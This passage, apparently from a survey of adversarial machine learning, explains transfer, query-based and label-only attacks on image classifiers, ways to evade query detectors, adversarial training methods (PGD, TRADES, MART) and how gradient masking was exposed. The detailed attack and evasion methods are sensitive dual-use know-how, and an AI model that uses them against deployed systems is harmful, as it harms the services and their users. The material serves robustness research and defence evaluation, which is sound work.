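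The attacker can also use several substitutes at once, since a perturbation that fools three networks is more likely to fool a fourth. Dong and colleagues average the networks' logits and compute the cross-entropy loss from the result. With three substitutes and momentum, they fooled Inception-v3, which was not among the three, on 87.9% of images. Averaging the probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging the losses gave 81.9%. Logit averaging with momentum won both attack contests at a 2017 NIPS competition.

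Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) re-ran about a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. The table shows success rates for untargeted perturbations made on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with ε = 16/255. VGG-16 is also convolutional, while ViT is a vision transformer, a quite different architecture that divides the image into patches.

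| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| With momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| With momentum and input diversity | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
| OPS, which combines many random transformations and perturbations | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

The last column is misleading because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, apparently including images that the model gets wrong without any attack. This probably accounts for most of even the weakest attack's 40% success rate. The other columns show real progress since 2018, though many recent attacks achieve it by computing gradients for many altered copies of the image at every step. Several newer attacks did worse than older ones.

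The budget of 16/255 is also a problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that a change this large can lower any model's accuracy by degrading the image, whether or not the models share a weakness. They recommend a budget of 4/255 and counting only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

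### Why perturbations transfer

If two models' decision boundaries are in nearly the same places, a perturbation that crosses one boundary will often cross the other. Liu and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2016. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Tramèr and colleagues later found that the boundaries of two models were on average closer to each other than the images were to either boundary, even for adversarially trained models.

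A related measure is the angle between the substitute's and target's gradients. In tests on MNIST digits, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that the more closely these gradients aligned, the more the perturbation made on the substitute resembled the one an attacker would have made on the target.

Neither finding explains why separately trained models should agree. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposes that images contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can reverse. Models trained on different samples of the same kind of data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns, so an attack on those patterns works on all of them.

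Transfer also seems to depend more on what a model has learned than on its architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found weak transfer between two models of the same architecture when only one was robust, and stronger transfer between robust models of different architectures. Architecture still has some influence. *STROKE* (October 2026), which presents an attack that covers a small part of the image, reported moderate transfer between related convolutional networks and less between convolutional networks and transformers.

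### Why a chosen class is harder

Targeted perturbations transfer less well than untargeted ones, probably because models' boundaries are more similar in position than in which class lies beyond them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that one team's untargeted attack at the 2017 competition transferred to undefended networks at rates of around 90%, but that the team concluded its targeted attack did not transfer well. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated the probability that a targeted perturbation would transfer for individual images. The average was 0.02, and no image scored above 0.6.

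Zhao, Liu and Larson showed in 2021 that part of the difficulty came from stopping the attacks too soon, since targeted attacks need many more steps than untargeted ones. They also replaced cross-entropy, whose gradient fades as the substitute's confidence in the target class rises, with the negative of that class's logit. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) re-ran this attack with a ResNet-50 as the substitute. Against one target network it succeeded on 31.4% of images after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. Against another it reached only 10.9% after 300 steps, so more steps alone don't solve the problem.

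In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the best targeted attack on the ViT model succeeded on 41.5% of images, less than half the best untargeted rate. Against the adversarially trained model, every targeted attack except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images. OPS succeeded on 45.2%. This result needs confirmation, because it is more than twice the OPS rate against the undefended VGG-16 and conflicts with the benchmark's conclusion that targeted attacks do poorly against defences.

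### Estimating gradients from probabilities

When the target returns probabilities, an attacker can compute a loss F for any image and estimate its gradient by experiment. The direct way is finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ (F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 for all the others. This takes two queries for each value, so one full gradient for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image costs 6,144 queries, and a ten-step attack costs 61,440. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a single gradient costs 301,056. ZOO, one of the best-known query attacks, uses finite differences, as *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) notes. The usual allowance is far smaller. *STROKE*, for instance, limits the attacker to 10,000 queries per image,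 which would pay for one complete CIFAR-10 gradient but not for two.

Evolution strategies change all the values at once. Ilyas and colleagues add random noise δᵢ to the image, query the result, and weight each noise pattern by the loss it produced:

∇F ≈ (1/σn) · Σ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ), summed over n queries,

where σ sets the size of the noise. They use each pattern twice, once added and once subtracted, which makes the estimate less noisy. Patterns that raise the loss count for more in the sum than those that lower it, so the sum tends to point uphill. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with the estimate.

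The attacker can choose n. With n = 50, a ten-step attack needs 500 queries instead of 61,440, but the gradient estimate is less accurate. Fifty queries test only 25 separate directions out of 3,072, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. This is still better than a purely random direction, which would typically have a cosine of only 0.02 and would point downhill half the time. Many steps in a roughly useful direction, each using few queries, can achieve more than one exact step.

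Ilyas and colleagues also considered services that reveal only the top few classes. In that case, the attacker starts from an image of the desired class and gradually changes it to resemble the original image, while keeping the desired class on the list.

### Square Attack

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It is a random search, and for an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

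1. It adds vertical stripes to the image, raising or lowering every value by the full ε.
2. It picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets all the values inside to either ε above or ε below the original.
3. It queries the target and keeps the change if the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class has shrunk. Otherwise it undoes the change.
4. It repeats this with squares that become smaller as the attack goes on.

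Square Attack uses one query for each change it tries, so a limit of 10,000 queries allows almost 10,000 attempts. Square changes work well because convolutional networks respond to patterns in neighbouring pixels, while scattered changes of the same size partly cancel out. AutoAttack includes Square Attack because a defence cannot stop it by making gradients useless.

### When the target returns only a label

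A label does not change until the image crosses a decision boundary, so small changes to the original tell the attacker nothing. Decision-based attacks therefore start on the other side of the boundary, with an image that the target already misclassifies, and move it closer to the original.

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, uses a random walk. Each step moves the image slightly sideways, at a constant distance from the original, and then slightly towards the original. If the target model still gives a wrong label, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise, it tries another direction. Most of these queries provide very little information, because the attack uses rejected moves only to adjust its step sizes.

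HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, learns from failures too. Each round has three parts:

1. A binary search finds the boundary on the line between the misclassified image and the original. The attack queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the position down to about a thousandth of the line's length.
2. At the boundary, the attack adds small random changes and queries each result. It adds up the changes that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the right one. The sum estimates the direction at right angles to the boundary.
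3. The attack moves the image in that direction, further into the misclassified region. The next binary search, from this new position, usually meets the boundary at a point closer to the original.

If each round used 100 queries to test random changes and about a dozen for the rest, 10,000 queries would allow around 90 rounds. HopSkipJump completes fewer than that because it tests more changes in later rounds, when it needs a more accurate direction.

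### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training protects better against transferred perturbations than against white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues made perturbations with seven steps of PGD on one CIFAR-10 network and tested them on a separately trained network with the same architecture. The table shows accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Perturbation made on | Standard target | Adversarially trained target |
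|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| A standard network | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| An adversarially trained network | 79.7% | 64.2% |
| The target itself | 4.1% | 50.0% |

Perturbations computed on a standard network barely affected the adversarially trained target. Those computed on a robust substitute that the attacker had trained did much more damage, though less than perturbations computed with the target's own weights.

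*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found the same on ImageNet with newer attacks and a budget of 4/255, measuring success on 5,000 images. LGV is a transfer attack that uses many variants of one substitute, TREMBA combines substitutes with queries, and SignFlip is a decision-based attack. The last column covers four of the most robust models available at the time.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Four top models |
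|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 0.9–1.1% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.1–1.5% |
| SignFlip | below 40% | 4.3% | 1.3–1.7% |
| Square Attack | above 40% | 16.1% | 8.6–8.9% |
| AutoAttack (mostly white-box) | not reported | 43.8% | 26–28% |

The transfer attacks in this table used standard substitutes, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. When Djilani and colleagues switched to robust substitutes, the success rate against robust targets rose by about six points on average. For BASES, which uses the target's answers to adjust the weight of each substitute, it rose from 1.3% to 12.6% against one of the top models. Against an undefended target, the switch reduced BASES's success rate from 81% to 18%.

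Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 models and found that perturbations from adversarially trained models transferred better than those from standard ones. This is hard to reconcile with the results against undefended targets in the experiments behind both tables. The strength of the adversarial training may explain the difference, since Djilani and colleagues chose extremely robust substitutes and mention other work on mildly robust ones. An attacker who doesn't know how a target was trained can include both standard and adversarially trained models in an ensemble.

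Shared weaknesses are more serious for purification, which tries to clean an image before classifying it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PGD through one such defence and tested the resulting images on eight others. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation size of only 4/255. But all the systems used the same classifier after the purifier, so a real attacker who also had to guess the classifier would probably do worse.

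### Detecting and disrupting queries

A query attack sends the target hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight, a defence that Li, Shan and colleagues published in 2022, stores a compact fingerprint of every image it receives and flags new images that closely match earlier ones. Opening more accounts could get an attacker past a per-user query limit but is not enough to evade Blacklight, which compares images regardless of which account sent them.

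But the attacker can adapt to the detector. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (cited in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, a 2025 study of black-box attacks under realistic conditions) describes an attacker who finds by experiment how different two queries must be to avoid detection, then chooses step sizes and random changes that stay above that threshold. Detection also doesn't stop a pure transfer attack, which may send the target only one image.

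Other defences make the model's answers less useful to an attacker, so that adversarial examples are harder to find, though they still exist. Djilani and colleagues describe several. One adds random noise to each incoming image, so that a small difference between two answers may be due to the noise. Another randomises the network's internal features, which reportedly reduces accuracy less for the same protection. A third alters the logits to steer score-based attacks in the wrong direction without changing the label. An attacker can reduce the effect of noise by repeating queries and averaging the answers, though this takes more queries, and can avoid the altered logits by using a decision-based attack. Ordinary preprocessing, such as resizing, made attacks about seven times less effective when the attacker didn't know about it, but attacks designed to account for it easily overcame it.

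### Low success rates and white-box robustness

A failed black-box attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed white-box attack, because the attacker had less information to search with. On the four top models in Djilani and colleagues' test, Square Attack found adversarial examples for about 9% of images, while AutoAttack found them for about three times as many.

Djilani and colleagues found that models with better results against AutoAttack usually resisted black-box attacks better, but the AutoAttack ranking did not reliably predict black-box robustness. The model that ranked second against AutoAttack combined a robust network with a standard one, and several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled plain adversarially trained models with much lower AutoAttack scores. These attacks probably exploited the standard network, which resembled the substitute models used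 to craft them.

Mądry and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network only on one-step FGSM examples. It classified 67.6% of images correctly when the perturbations came from a smaller standard network, but 0.0% when they came from running PGD on the network itself within the same budget.

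## How adversarial training and retraining work

Training on adversarial examples does not by itself make a network robust, as the failure of the FGSM-trained network against PGD shows. The outcome depends on how strong the training attack is and on which version of the network it targets. A defender can choose between three procedures:

- One-off retraining: attack a finished network once, add the adversarial examples to the training set with their correct labels, and train again.
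- Repeated retraining: attack the retrained network too, add the new examples, and go on in rounds.
- Adversarial training: attack every batch of images with the network's current weights, just before the update that uses the batch.

### One round or many

One-off retraining fails because its adversarial examples exploit the old network's weaknesses. Suppose a network tells cats from ships by a faint texture, A, and another faint texture, B, separates the classes equally well. The attack reverses A and leaves B alone, because B has no influence on this network's answers. A is then unreliable in the enlarged training set, but B still separates the classes perfectly, so the retrained network can switch to B, and a new attack only has to reverse B. If the defender adds those examples too, neither texture is reliable, and the next network has to use something the attacker cannot reverse within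 the budget, such as the object's shape.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed this weakness on ImageNet. A network was trained partly on perturbations made against other networks with fixed weights. With a budget of 16/256, perturbations transferred from networks not used in its training caused errors on at most 34% of images. A new attack on its own weights, using a single gradient step from a random start, caused errors on about 65%. A network retrained only once would probably do no better, because this one had also trained on one-step attacks against its own current weights.

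A defender who tests the retrained network only on the old adversarial examples will miss its vulnerability to new ones. Even the much more robust CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD was far more accurate on perturbations made against a standard network than on new ones made against itself.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned repeated retraining into an algorithm called RAD. They had spam filters in mind, so only the malicious items in the training set change:

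1. Train a classifier on the current training set.
2. For each original malicious item, compute the attacker's best altered version against this classifier.
3. Add every altered version that is not yet in the set, and keep all the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until an entire round produces nothing new.

RAD's stopping rule guarantees a limit on the classifier's loss under attack. When RAD stops, the training set already contains the best attack on each training item, so the loss under attack cannot exceed the loss on the enlarged set, which training has just minimised. This guarantee covers only the training data, and it holds only if the attack always finds the best alteration and the defender neither drops nor reweights the added examples. For an approximate attack with random restarts, Li and colleagues prove a weaker bound that holds with high probability.

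In the tests on emails and MNIST digits, RAD usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds, so the attack was still finding new examples well after the first round. Retrained classifiers kept high accuracy under attack even when the attacker faced only a small penalty for altering inputs, and they did about as well on unaltered data as before retraining. But most of these tests used the same kind of attack as the training, so they give little evidence about stronger attacks.

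RAD suits small models that train quickly. If each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gained a new version in every round, the twentieth round would train on a million images, and the defender would have trained the network twenty times. Adversarial training avoids the growing training set and repeated training by generating adversarial examples for each batch, using them for one update and discarding them. It lacks RAD's guarantee, because the final network may no longer resist perturbations used earlier in training.

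### The min-max objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the worst loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker uses. In practice nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training loop uses PGD to approximate it. For CIFAR-10 it ran as follows:

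1. Draw a batch of training images, and crop and flip them at random, as in ordinary training.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8 grey levels.
3. Holding the weights fixed, take seven PGD steps of 2 grey levels each to raise the loss on the true label.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still with their true labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights to lower this loss, discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

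The update does not use the unaltered images directly. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per image, because each image gets a new random start every time training returns to it.

Adversarial training can also start from a network that has already had ordinary training, which makes it a form of retraining. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on only clean images for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates, and found that this delay did no significant harm. Longer delays, of up to 40,000 updates, reduced accuracy under large perturbations by as much as four points.

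### Why the gradient at the attacked image works

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant. But the defender wants to lower the worst-case loss,

φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y),

and when the weights change, the worst perturbation changes too. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says that this second change can be ignored under certain conditions. If L is smooth in the weights and a single perturbation δ* is the worst, then

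∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The gradient of the worst-case loss can be computed with δ* held fixed because δ* already maximises the loss, so a small permitted shift in it can't increase the loss to first order. For example, the toy loss θδ − δ²/2 has one weight, θ, and one pixel value, δ. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, which gives a worst-case loss of θ²/2 with gradient θ. Differentiating the original loss with δ held fixed gives δ, which also equals θ. If θ is 2, both methods give a gradient of 2. An attack that stopped early, at δ = 1, would give a gradient of 1, which has the right direction but half the size.

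Real networks don't meet the conditions. Their loss has kinks, because common layers replace negative numbers with zero or keep only the largest of several values. Mądry and colleagues expect no trouble from this, since training will practically never land exactly on a kink. A more serious gap is that PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest. They respond by treating the neighbourhood of that local maximum as if it were the whole permitted region. The update then makes progress against perturbations in that neighbourhood, but the argument doesn't guarantee progress against those elsewhere in the permitted region.

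When several perturbations are equally bad, a training update can also raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues state that the update direction lowers it even in this case, but they prove only that the loss rises in the opposite direction. Suppose two perturbations cause losses of 1 + θ and 1 − θ, and θ is 0, so both losses are 1. If the attack returns the first, its gradient is 1, and training lowers θ, say to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.9, but the second rises to 1.1 and becomes the new worst case. The next attack will find the second perturbation, and training will push θ back up. Near-ties may be common in practice, since the separate maxima that PGD found were almost equally high.

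The case for the method is therefore mainly empirical. During training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on freshly attacked images fell steadily.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact formula and the defender needs no attack at all. Let y be +1 or −1, and define the margin as y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is the one that FGSM makes, and it lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁. With the usual logistic loss, adversarial training minimises the average of

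log(1 + exp(−[y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁])).

For 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, every margin shrinks by 0.96, as computed earlier for FGSM. Smaller weights or larger margins can limit the damage.

This resembles weight decay, a standard way to discourage large weights. Its ℓ1 form adds c‖w‖₁ to the loss, where c is a constant, while adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty inside the loss can nearly disappear when margins are large. In the example, the loss doubles from 0.47 to 0.95 for an image with a margin of 0.5, but rises by only 0.004 for an image with a margin of 6. Weight decay adds the same amount whatever the margin. But if a classifier is too simple to reach large margins, adversarial training makes its poor fit worse.

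Weight decay overestimates the damage from a perturbation even more when there are many classes, because it acts as though one perturbation could do the maximum damage to every class score at once. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. Weight decay on the first layer was too strong even with c = 0.0025, and left the network with more than 5% errors on its training set. Smaller values of c let training succeed but brought no benefit.

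### First results, 2014 to 2017

Szegedy and colleagues had tried training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and FGSM made this practical by generating adversarial images much faster. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the network changed. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

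In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", ordinary accuracy was at least as important a goal as resistance to attack. Adversarial training lowered the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. The network became only partly resistant to attack, and its average confidence on the adversarial examples it misclassified was still 81.4%. All of this evidence came from experiments with a one-step attack.

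Kurakin and colleagues applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet. They replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial versions and chose a random perturbation budget for each, since a network trained with one fixed budget resisted only that budget. Their attack took one step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. With a budget of 16 grey levels, adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than a percentage point. But the trained network's accuracy fell to 1.5% when the attack took many small steps. Training on multi-step examples did not help, and they suspected that much larger networks would be needed for it to work.

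Kurakin and colleagues also found that one network trained on FGSM examples classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly, but only 76.6% of clean images. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label in a simple and predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when they used the least likely class instead of the true label, and also when they used several steps. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label.

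That explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even with perturbations made without the true label. It suggests that one-step training can bend the loss surface so that a step along the gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it.

Tramèr and colleagues explained why this can happen. A network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by acquiring gradients that make the one-step attack fail while stronger perturbations still exist. They examined the ImageNet network from Kurakin and colleagues and found signs of misleading gradients. The cosine of the angle between one-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.13 in a standard network but only 0.02 in the adversarially trained one. The plain one-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of images, not far above the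 22.0% error rate on clean images. When the attack took a small random step before the gradient step, with the same total budget, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps produced an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one that followed the network's own gradient.

Ensemble adversarial training takes the adversarial examples for each batch either from the network being trained or from one of a few pre-trained networks with fixed weights. The network being trained cannot weaken the examples from the fixed networks as it learns. This method lowered the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to the 34% reported above, while the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. Using three fixed networks instead of two made little difference, so the gain came mainly from generating attacks on separate networks, and less from the variety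 of those networks. The method does not defend against attackers who can see the network's weights. Attackers lacked that access in the 2017 NIPS competition, where a larger network trained this way ranked first among 70 entries in the first round.

Mądry and colleagues dealt with misleading gradients by using a stronger training attack, and in 2017 they reported the first substantial robustness to multi-step white-box attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10:

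| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (ℓ∞) | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Attack in training | 40 PGD steps | 7 PGD steps |
| Strongest attack in the test | 100 PGD steps, 20 restarts | 20 PGD steps |
| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The figure of 47.04% given earlier for the CIFAR-10 network comes from slightly different PGD settings.

Network size affected how well adversarial training worked, as Kurakin and colleagues had suspected. Very small networks learned to classify clean MNIST digits, but under PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary because the boundary must stay outside the whole region of permitted changes around each image.

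The 89% result on MNIST is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Mądry and colleagues found that their network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that these applied a brightness threshold. Since the digits are almost purely black and white, a threshold removes most small perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues report that converting each pixel to pure black or white gives similar robustness without any adversarial training. However, Mądry and colleagues could not reproduce their network's robustness by building in its tricks by hand, so thresholds may not explain all of it. Thresholding does not work this way on photographs, and the network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified more than half the test images under attack.

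### TRADES and MART

The min-max loss has no setting, apart from ε, for how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one by splitting the errors under attack into two groups: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has 10% of the first kind and 40% of the second. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

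L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), to measure how far an attack can move the network's probabilities from those it gives the clean image. Lowering this term pushes the decision boundary away from the image, whether or not the label is correct. The training attack maximises the same term. It must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the clean image.

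The factor 1/λ sets the trade-off between the two kinds of error. At zero only clean accuracy counts, while a very large value favours a classifier that never changes its answer, even if that means giving every image the same label. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
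| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, with a smaller budget of 0.1, clean accuracy barely changed. With a larger CIFAR-10 network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network by Mądry and colleagues under the same attack.

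Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested whether all training images matter equally. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 13% of its clean training images. When they retrained it without attacking those images, robust accuracy dropped sharply, but leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unattacked made little difference. Changing the strength of the attack on the misclassified images had little effect, while adding a divergence term like that of TRADES for those images raised robust accuracy considerably.

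Their method, MART, builds this into the loss:

BCE(f(x + δ), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) · (1 − p_y(x)).

BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image plus −log(1 − the largest wrong probability). The extra term penalises high probability on any wrong class. The divergence term is multiplied by 1 − p_y(x), which is large when the network gives the clean image's true class a low probability, so the term mainly affects those images. The attack is ordinary PGD on cross-entropy.

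The cat photograph shows how the losses differ. The attack changed its probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10, a divergence of 0.12.

| Method | Terms | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.41 (clean cross-entropy) | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 0.85 (cross-entropy under attack) | 0.85 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 0.41 + 0.74 (divergence) | 1.15 |
| MART, λ = 6 | 0.85 + 0.64 (extra penalty) + 0.25 (weighted divergence) | 1.74 |

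The total losses are not comparable across methods, but each term's share of its total is informative. Most of the TRADES loss comes from the divergence. In MART this term is small because the network gave "cat" a fairly high probability on the clean image. If that probability had been only 0.2, the same divergence would have added more than twice as much to the loss.

MART's λ balances fitting the attacked images against keeping the model's answers stable on hard images. This role differs from that of the factor in TRADES because MART has no separate loss for the labels of clean images. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 50 and found MART less sensitive to the choice than TRADES. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MART reached 55.6% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, against 50.3% for TRADES and 47.6% for standard adversarial training. All three had clean accuracies between 83%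 and 84%. MART's lead over TRADES was slightly larger under an attack with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss.

The TRADES and MART losses still serve as templates. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, an agent running on Qwen 3.6 Plus had to design an adversarial trainer. The agent combined the attack and divergence term from TRADES with weights that emphasise hard images, much as MART does.

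### The cost of training

Almost all the extra computation comes from the inner attack. Suppose that running a batch forward through the network takes one unit of computation. Computing the gradient for the pixels takes about one more unit, and computing the gradient for the weights as well adds roughly one more. An ordinary training update then takes three units, and each PGD step, which skips the weight gradient, takes two. With a ten-step attack, one update takes 20 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times the normal amount. TRADES computes weight gradients for both the clean and the attacked images, which brings the total to 26 units, or 8.7 times the normal amount.

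Bartoldson and colleagues, in a study of how robustness scales with computation, also count about nine times the computation of a normal iteration. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than ten times. Software that needlessly computes the weight gradients at every attack step would raise the factor to eleven. By the same count, the 40-step attack on MNIST multiplies the computation by almost 28, which is practical only because the network is tiny. FGSM training takes about 1.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is why the early work on ImageNet relied on one-step attacks.

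## Re-testing published defences with stronger attacks

The researchers who designed TRADES and MART reported the robust accuracies given above and chose the attacks used to measure them. These figures are only upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. An outsider's re-test can therefore refute a reported accuracy but can't prove it. A re-test that fails to lower the figure still makes it more believable, especially if the attackers tried hard.

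### How a defence hides its gradients

Most refuted defences suffered from gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist within the budget. Attacks like PGD then fail, and the network looks robust.

Defensive distillation was an early and influential example. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, and records the probabilities it gives to each training image. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce these probabilities, also at temperature T. The defender sets T back to 1 before using the second network. With T = 100, this defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

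Carlini and Wagner traced this to the second network's logits, which become about 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division during training. In their measurements, the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. At T = 1, logits this large push the top probability so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy usually rounds to zero, as in the cat example when all the logits grew a hundredfold. Dividing the logits by T again was enough to get the old L-BFGS attack working. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use the logits directly, succeeded on every image. The average ℓ2 change they needed on CIFAR-10 was 0.60 instead of 0.33, so distillation made the network slightly harder to fool, but much less so than one would expect from the reported 0.5% success rate.

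Saturated outputs are one cause of masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three more:

- A step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values or compressing the image as a JPEG.
- Randomness, which makes the gradient from a single run a poor guide to the next run.
- A long loop of computation before the classifier, for instance one that repeatedly adjusts the image to look more natural. Gradients passed back through so many steps tend to shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

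### Getting around a missing gradient

The attacker can deal with randomness by averaging gradients over many random draws. For steps without a derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended classifier unchanged to get its output, but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

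Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. Values of 110 and 111 both become 96, so the true derivative is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. But rounding leaves the image roughly unchanged, so the attacker can compute the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and apply it directly to the original, as if rounding did nothing. If that gradient points towards a brighter pixel, two steps of 2 grey levels raise the value from 110 to 114, which rounds to 128. A change of 4 levels, well inside the usual budget of 8, therefore changes the classifier's input by 32.

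BPDA uses an approximate gradient, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. BPDA should use the approximation only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

If a defence uses a long loop to turn any image into one that a generator could have produced, the attacker can search among the generator's own images. The loop should leave these images unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient through it.

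### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect masking:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

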